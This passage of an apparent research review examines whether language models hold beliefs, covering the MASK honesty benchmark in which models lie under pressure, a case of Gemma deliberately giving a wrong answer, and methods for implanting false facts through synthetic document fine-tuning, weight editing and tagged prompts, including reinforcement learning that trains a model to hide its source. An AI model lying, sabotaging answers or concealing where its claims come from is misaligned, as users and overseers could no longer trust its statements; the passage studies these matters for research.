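On the second condition, choices clearly moved with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations. Six were inconclusive, including all four for diabetes, and Llama's choices about fever violated the condition.

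Some of the extra information may come from noise in the model's answers. When the researchers repeated a probability question, a model's answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If each answer reflects a steady belief plus random error, a separate choice based on the same belief gives more evidence of what that belief is, so the answer and the choice together predict the outcome better than the answer alone. A model could therefore fail the test without deliberately leaving anything out. A model could also pass while misreporting its beliefs, if it did so skilfully enough to meet both conditions.

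Smaller models do worse. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, told models what each kind of mistake would cost, which determines the right choice for any given probability. If acting needlessly costs *c*₁ and failing to act when necessary costs *c*₂, acting is better whenever the probability is at least

*p*\* = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

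In one case, supporting a student who doesn't need it costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out at about 9% (100/1,100) or higher. Six open models with 2 to 12 billion weights made two kinds of error. They made choices that were inconsistent with the probability they had just stated, and they changed that probability when shown the costs, although the evidence about the student was the same.

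The researchers then fine-tuned the models on probabilities the models had given earlier, paired with the choices those probabilities implied. This made the models substantially more consistent, even on subjects and wordings left out of the training. A model can therefore give a sensible probability without having learned to act on it.

### Why coherent probabilities are a separate matter

A model can act on the probabilities it states even when they are incoherent. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of heart disease. In other conversations, it gives a 50% chance that the patient's heart trace is abnormal, a 50% chance of disease if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Those answers imply a 30% chance of disease, not 40%, so the model's probabilities are incoherent. But if it refers every patient whose chance of disease it puts at 35% or more, and nobody else, its decisions still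 match what it states.

Model B gives a 30% probability of the disease, and its other answers imply the same figure. Yet among the patients to whom it assigns 30%, it refers only those with high blood pressure, although blood pressure did not affect the probability it gave. If blood pressure helps to predict the disease, Model B's probabilities are coherent but do not fully explain its decisions.

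*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tested whether models' stated probabilities are coherent and whether the same models act on them. The models' probabilities were usually much less coherent than those of a statistical program trained on the true rates, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on coherence. Potash's finding that the best current models are nearly coherent is therefore not evidence that they act on the probabilities they state.

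### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict their plain factual beliefs when given a reason to. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a claim such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, such as drafting a press statement.

To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask about the claim three times without pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model identifies the position each answer takes. If the answers agree, that position counts as the model's belief. Otherwise, the model has "no belief" about the claim and cannot lie about it. The benchmark counts an answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and records evasive answers separately.

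The ten models in the main comparison lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. As a check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

Models trained with more computing power passed the consistency checks more often. They were also more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 with training compute) but less honest (−0.60). The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so examples where a model has no belief count as honest. Smaller models have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict, which could explain part of the decline in honesty.

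Some later models score much higher than those in the original tests, none of which was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Meta's Code World Model and similar figures for most of the models compared with it, but 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, though both were about average at a game in which an impostor has to deceive the other players. A model with a high score seldom lies in response to these prompts, but it may still be good at deceiving. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, so the strongest models of 2026 may score differently.

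### Belief or stable answering

Asking a model the same question three times mainly tests whether its answer is stable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradict themselves when researchers repeat a question, but that models fine-tuned to show a particular behaviour often do. Failing this test is therefore good evidence that a model lacks a settled belief, but passing it is weak evidence that the model has one.

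The indirect questions are a better test, because a memorised answer to one question will not answer the others, but they still only test how a model answers questions. Ren and colleagues write that a model that believes a fact will also use it in related tasks, such as giving directions, but their consistency check contains no such task. As Ward and colleagues observed of their own tests, consistent answers are evidence of belief only if we accept question-answering as a measure of belief. The improvement in consistency with scale may not be evidence of belief either, since larger models know more facts and a model that knows the answer will tend to repeat it.

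A model's answers can also be consistent with each other without anything stable behind them, as in Shanahan and colleagues' example of twenty questions. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) turns that game into an experiment. It treats giving contradictory answers and losing track of the secretly chosen object as separate failures, because a model could avoid the first and still commit the second.

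*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one group of MASK examples has no belief questions. The prompt supplies the facts, and the benchmark assumes that the model believes them.

### Why attribution is harder than with people or animals

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examined one of these examples. In the prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and there has been an incident nobody else knows about. The president arrives and asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, beginning with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK would count this as a lie. Smith and his colleagues doubt that the model took the situation to be real, and writing a false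 statement for a fictional character is not lying.

They explain the difficulty using what they call the intentional triad of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two, we can often work out the third. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. We can be fairly sure it wants to play. To find out whether it is trying to mislead its owner or has merely learned that whining opens the door, we can watch what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Every part of this method is less reliable with a language model.

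Models' beliefs change easily with context. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, researchers found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. They think the prompt had changed its belief about its own identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which suggests that it was not simply obeying the first prompt. MASK compares a model's answer under pressure with its answers in neutral conversations, so it assumes that the pressure prompt leaves the belief unchanged. The Qwen case shows that this assumption can fail. After MASK prompts, however, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

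Researchers also disagree about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, whereas we know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, claimed that the right answer would help to build a weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would probably not have explained this. It may have been trying both to refuse and to follow the format instruction.

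In an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, actions are hard to separate from words. We can catch a person lying when their conduct contradicts what they say, but if a chatbot makes two contradictory statements, neither is better evidence of what it believes. Models that write and run software also take actions, and Smith and colleagues think these may provide better evidence, though they warn that behaviour in realistic tasks has more possible explanations.

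### Attribution as prediction

Smith and his colleagues still accept talk of beliefs. They adopt a version of Dennett's intentional stance, accepting an attribution of belief to the extent that it predicts behaviour. For example, a programmer may notice that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software tool when the project uses another, correct this in the prompt, and get working code. Attributing the belief is useful here because it helps the programmer fix the problem, whatever is happening inside the model.

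Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put this reply to the test. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. The researchers then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one number, *z*, representing the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they assumed that

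log-odds of acting = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *z*,

where *β* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. If *α* is 2.77 and *β* is 2, a model with a belief of 20% recommends screening half the time, and one with a belief of 33% does so 80% of the time.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions well, and the reverse also held. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, they remained accurate on subjects and types of decision not used to fit the formula. Adding a second number for each case did not improve the predictions, and a single written probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is good evidence that the number a strong model writes is related to what guides its choices, though the study did not compare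 that number with next-word probabilities.

Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended on how the researchers described the stakes. A model should make the same choices whether it is told to screen if the chance of disease is at least 20%, told that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet that wins four points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. That could be caution about risk, but the difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

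The beliefs that best predict a model's choices may be specific to one conversation rather than shared across the whole model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Reasoning from another conversation also helped predict a model's choices, but reasoning from the same conversation usually helped more. This gives some support to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation creates a separate agent, although the agents here had much in common.

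These results meet the sceptic's objection only for decisions of this kind. The prompts usually stated the goal, the part of the triad that is normally missing, and gave the model no reason to hide what it thought. They also required reasoning before every answer, so a model could have worked out a new probability each time and applied the stated rule to it. This would not matter to an interpretationist, because the predictions succeed either way, but a representationalist would want to know whether the same internal state produced all 16 answers. In the White House example, the goal is in dispute. Gemini's reply is consistent both with "Gemini believes the documents are at risk and is lying" and with "Gemini is writing a scene about a liar", and only its behaviour in other situations could favour one reading.

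## False facts implanted by further training

Researchers can more easily judge whether a model holds a belief when they chose the belief and know what training produced it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They measured belief depth, which is how much an implanted fact behaves like knowledge gained in ordinary training. It has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in other tasks (generality), whether the fact survives challenge (robustness), and whether the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for true statements.

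### The false facts and how the researchers implanted them

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how plausible they should seem to the model beforehand.

| Grade | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False event from before the end of the model's training data | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights |
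| False event from after the end of that data | 5 | In December 2024, Syria's government crushed an uprising |

The cake claim was in the egregious group. In its full version, bakers also used frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences.

The simplest method was prompting. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.

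The next method, AlphaEdit, edits weights directly and is related to the technique that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It finds a layer that seems to store the old fact, then changes that layer's weights so that the activations for "the optimal temperature for cake baking" lead to "450°F" instead of "350°F". To protect other knowledge, it allows only changes that have little effect on how the layer processes a large sample of Wikipedia text.

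The last method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama to predict the text, as in pretraining. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million, and cost roughly $80 per claim to generate.

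### From cake recipes to bakery budgets

Slocum and colleagues tested generality by giving the models tasks that depended on the claim but didn't ask about it. For the cake claim, they asked for code for a smart oven, temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of bakeries' equipment maintenance budgets. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that had absorbed the claim might estimate a higher budget.

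Models given the false fact through prompting or synthetic documents often used it in such tasks, though less reliably when it was egregiously false. Edited models mostly did not use it. Another model was trained on documents claiming that human traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. It built the supposed effect into a trading program, cited it when advising a university on its finance courses, and used it to explain demand for courses combining finance and psychology. Its training had not included tasks like these. Training on English documents also changed answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

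Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that were too ambiguous to classify. The scores therefore cover only answers that could be classified, which may exclude, for example, a bakery budget that never mentions a temperature. The results for events after the training data ends are also less informative, because the unmodified model often already favoured the false version.

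The variety of the documents strongly affected how well the implanted facts generalized. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions the language model worked from when writing them. At the lowest setting, it only paraphrased the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim almost as well as models trained on more varied documents, but did much worse on the indirect tasks.

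The likely reason is that a model can learn to predict paraphrases by learning only a few associations, such as "bake at" with "450". To predict a document about oven maintenance, the model must also connect the temperature with wear and cost. This fits the experiments on reversed facts, where a model learned to go from a description to a name only when training required it. So two models could be trained on a claim equally often and give the same answer to a direct question, but differ in how much else they connect with the claim.

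Editing the weights did not produce these connections because AlphaEdit needs short statements that link a subject to an object. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into such statements, which was difficult for a story with several parts. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" does not identify the amendment. Adding its state, year and topic makes the sentence longer. The edit may then depend on that exact wording, because AlphaEdit attaches the new answer to the activations at the subject's last token, and these also carry information about all the words before it. Giving AlphaEdit many versions of each statement did not reliably help.

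Editing failed to implant detailed stories, but it may be better at changing one simple association. The failure suggests that a belief about the Kansas vote requires the model to connect associations as well as store them. The synthetic documents trained the model to make those connections.

### Pretending and persistence

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had recently been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The model trained on documents about the Kansas vote still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model immediately answered that voters had rejected it. In another test, Claude argued against the implanted facts over four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept their position and often tried to persuade Claude, while prompted models often gave way.

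More reasoning made little difference to whether models kept the implanted claims. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one answer about cakes, it cited 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F. Models switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of their reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training models to reason may not reward them for questioning firmly held facts, so a claim's survival through more reasoning may be weaker evidence of belief than it seems. Models with different training might question such facts more.

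Smith and colleagues point out that implanted beliefs, like any others, may be role-play. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true. The model answered direct questions much as a believer would, giving the false answer, but it often dropped the claim when told to examine its reasoning critically. It also gave far fewer false answers than the trained models when a false answer about a subtle claim or an earlier event could have caused real harm. The trained models therefore seem to be doing more than following an unstated instruction to pretend.

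The researchers also fine-tuned a model on chats whose system prompt called the claim false and told the model to act as if it were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. The researchers suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but did not change its ordinary answers.

A warning without an instruction to pretend was much less effective. Some documents opened with a statement that they were written to make language models believe something false, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as training on documents without the warning. Models learned these claims even though they easily recognised such documents as false when asked directly whether they were trustworthy. It also made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. This differs from the preference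 for reliable-looking sources described in the section on training text, perhaps because these documents did not contradict one another.

Good evidence ought to change a belief. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained models often abandoned the implanted claim. But the unmodified model was about as likely to abandon the truth when the search returned a detailed account of the false claim. The trained models' reversals do not show that the implanted beliefs were unusually weak, since some of a model's ordinary knowledge is just as easy to overturn.

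### A model with two laws of gravity

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two masses is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The implanted law replaced the square with the cube, which would cut the force to an eighth. After training on documents about this false law, the model used it to solve physics problems and to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it identified the law as false.

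One explanation is that the request gave the answer away, since the formula is an obvious thing to check when someone asks what is wrong with a text about gravity. But a similar request did not bring out the truth from the Kansas model, even with the added hint that another model with false beliefs had written the text. The Kansas model raised only a confused point about whether an abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

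The gravity model probably still had strong knowledge of the real law, and the request to criticise brought it out. Fine-tuning had made the false law the usual answer to physics questions without removing what the model had learned before. A useful control would be to ask the same model to criticise a text that stated the true law. If it labelled that law false too, it would only be responding to the request to find fault.

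This knowledge may have been hard to override because the false law conflicts with facts that are repeated many times in training text, such as the length of Jupiter's year. For a planet in a circular orbit at distance *r* from the Sun, the length of the year is proportional to *r*^1.5 under the real law and to *r*² under the false one. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. If both laws give Earth the same year, Jupiter's year should last about 12 Earth years under the real law (5.2^1.5) but about 27 under the false one (5.2²). A false result for one Kansas vote conflicts with far fewer other facts.

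The other results fit this explanation. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the unmodified model assigned to the false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well training implanted the claim, on most measures. Egregious claims also needed more distinct documents. One such claim was that programmers widely use comments telling reviewers to ignore the code below. After training on 40,000 different documents, 80% of the model's answers fitted this claim, compared with 50% after the same number of steps on 2,000 repeated documents.

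Whether the model believes the inverse-cube law may not have a yes-or-no answer. The model is disposed to use the law when calculating and to reject it when criticising, which a dispositionalist could call in-between believing. These two dispositions also fail any reasonable test of coherence. A researcher who gave the model only physics problems would conclude that the implantation had worked, and one who asked only for criticism would conclude that it had failed.

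### What the activations show

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the edited models' activations represented the implanted claims as true. They trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about the broad categories things belong to, such as whether a particular airline is a company or an artist. They then applied the probe to the implanted and correct answers to questions about the claims. For a question about the temperature for baking a cake, the implantation passed if the probe classed 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

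Most claims passed the probe test, except the most egregious ones, whether the researchers implanted them by prompting or with documents. Passing is weak evidence of lasting belief, because prompted models usually dropped the same claims under pressure. Like the long conversations in an earlier section, a prompt seems able to reverse a probe's readings without producing a settled belief.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for every topic. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which topics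 had appeared in the synthetic documents.

The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all five about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. So the model represented the less plausible claims differently from genuine knowledge, even though it often acted on them.

This difference may reflect the style of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief. When the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to interpret a similar probe, they found that it relied partly on features for false claims and impossible scenarios, but also on features for how normal or surprising something was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. The probe's failures to find a difference are also inconclusive, because a probe trained on more topics might have found one.

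### Facts supplied in a tag

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires a new training run for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its system prompt. In one training example, the tag contained the false claim that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared, followed by a document that treated the claim as true. The model learned to predict the document but not the tag. Some examples used true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

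They then put new false claims in the tag and asked the model questions. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. An answer does not count if it begins "According to the facts provided", or if that phrase appears only in the model's written reasoning.

On simple questions about claims outside the training data, the reported rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. These figures may include answers that mention the source, since Sutradhar and Roger also report rates of about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000 for answers that never mention it. The training and test claims also came from the same generator. On claims from two public collections, the rate for answers that did not mention the source rose from about 0.16 after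 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

These models had learned a general rule for using the tag, so they could have been following that rule instead of believing the claims. Results for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, make this more likely. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on new claims about 90% of the time, but it did so without mentioning the source in at most 20% of answers.

When challenged, the 8-billion-weight model also gave up false claims more often than models trained separately on a single claim did in a similar test. The researchers asked the model whether a claim was accurate, then told it twice that reliable sources disagreed. The tag-trained model held to the false claim throughout in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

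### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tag. Another language model gave a reward of 1 to answers that treated the claim as true and never cited the prompt, and 0 to all others. The training raised the belief rate on several tests, and the share of conversations in which the model kept affirming the claim after both challenges rose to 55%.

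But the reward is 1 both for a model that believes a claim and for one that has learned to hide where it got the claim. Once training directly rewards a sign of belief, that sign becomes weaker evidence, even if the model does now believe the claim. The sign can be a very poor measure of belief. In one failed training run, the model learned to write almost no reasoning, which gave it little chance to mention the tag, and its belief rate reached 100%.

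Sutradhar and Roger wanted a source of evidence that the reward had not directly trained, so they used the Jacobian lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into words. A simpler method applies the model's final word-scoring step directly to those activations, but later layers may move the information to other positions before that step. The Jacobian lens therefore converts the activations before scoring words. It does this with the Jacobian, a table of how much each final-layer number changes when each middle-layer number changes slightly, which it estimates from sample texts.

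Suppose a middle layer's activations are (1, 0), and later layers move the first number to the second position and triple it. The lens converts (1, 0) to (0, 3). If the second number at the final layer raises the score of "false", the lens can show "false" even though reading (1, 0) directly would not.

The researchers counted how many of the lens's top ten words meant something like "wrong" or "mistaken" in English or Chinese. This table gives the average count just after the model read the tagged fact.

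| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | False facts it did not learn | 0.324 |
| Trained to use the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to use the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model's activations seem to mark tagged falsehoods as false, but the tag-trained model's do not. This is evidence against the idea that the trained model recognises each claim as false but hides this. However, training also lowered the signal for false statements in the system prompt outside the tag, from 1.74 words in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34. Some of the change is therefore a general loss of the signal. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so the loss is probably not just a fault of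 the original lens.

Before reinforcement learning, the readings also did not predict which claims the tag-trained model would defend, as the correlation between the falsity count and how often the model stood by a claim was 0.03. Afterwards it was −0.37, so the model tended to stand by a claim more often when its readings contained fewer falsity words. The absence of signs of disbelief does not show that the model believes the claims. It may treat the tag as setting the terms of the conversation, much as a reader can follow a novel without repeatedly thinking "false".

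### Effects on the rest of the model

Implanting a false fact can make a model bring up the topic when nobody asked about it. For example, a model trained on documents falsely claiming that a committee had unanimously recommended Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug when asked for career advice in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced this problem. So did placing a marker before each synthetic document, because the model could learn that the topic usually follows the marker.

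*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied such effects for five false claims, including the one about cakes. Using fewer synthetic documents or adding unrelated text reduced the traces in the activations, but also affected how strongly the model held the false claim. Slocum and colleagues found that adding ordinary text could reduce the traces while preserving the implanted belief, though this required much more training.

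Sutradhar and Roger found a broader effect on how models distinguish real things from invented ones. Using a test developed by Nutter and colleagues, they asked models whether "orrenite", an invented mineral, was real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They repeated this for 24 invented things and 24 real ones of the same kinds.

| Model | Average probability that real things are real | Average probability that invented things are real | Difference |
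|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to use the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Training models on one false fact made them much more likely to accept as real other invented things that the fact did not mention. It hardly affected how they treated famous fictional things such as Hogwarts, which they still recognised as fictional with a probability of about 0.94. Accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics tests did not fall noticeably, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

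The training documents confidently described people, studies and effects that did not exist, which may have taught the models that unfamiliar names are usually real. Training meant to add one belief therefore also changed how the models judged unrelated things, which again conflicts with Ramsey and colleagues' expectation that beliefs are discrete. The effect may depend on the training method, because Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents per fact and do not mention adding the ordinary web text that Slocum and colleagues used.

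### Whether passing these tests would be enough

Smith and colleagues argue that checking an implanted belief is essentially the same problem as checking any other belief of a model. A researcher who knows what the training documents claimed knows what to look for, but still has to find out whether the model came to believe it. They also expect a belief's sensitivity to context to depend mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. The difference between the Kansas vote and the law of gravity supports this expectation.

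Belief depth also compares an implanted fact only with the model's other knowledge, so if the model had no beliefs at all, even a perfectly implanted fact would not be one. The comparison requires testing ordinary facts in the same way. A version of Llama discussed in an earlier section abandoned about a third of true statements when told that experts disagreed, so implanted facts abandoned at the same rate might be no weaker than genuine ones.

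Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions include accuracy and coherence. An implanted falsehood fails the accuracy condition by design, although they allow that beliefs formed from artificial text might instead need to be reasonable given that text. Coherence needs to be tested more directly, for example by checking whether the probabilities the model assigns to the cake claim, its negation and related claims are consistent.

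A dispositionalist or an interpretationist would probably credit a model with the belief if it passed every behavioural test, but a representationalist would still want to find the internal state responsible. If changing one internal state from 450°F to 350°F also corrected the oven code, the safety rules and the maintenance budget, that would be much better evidence of a single belief than three separate answers that happen to agree.
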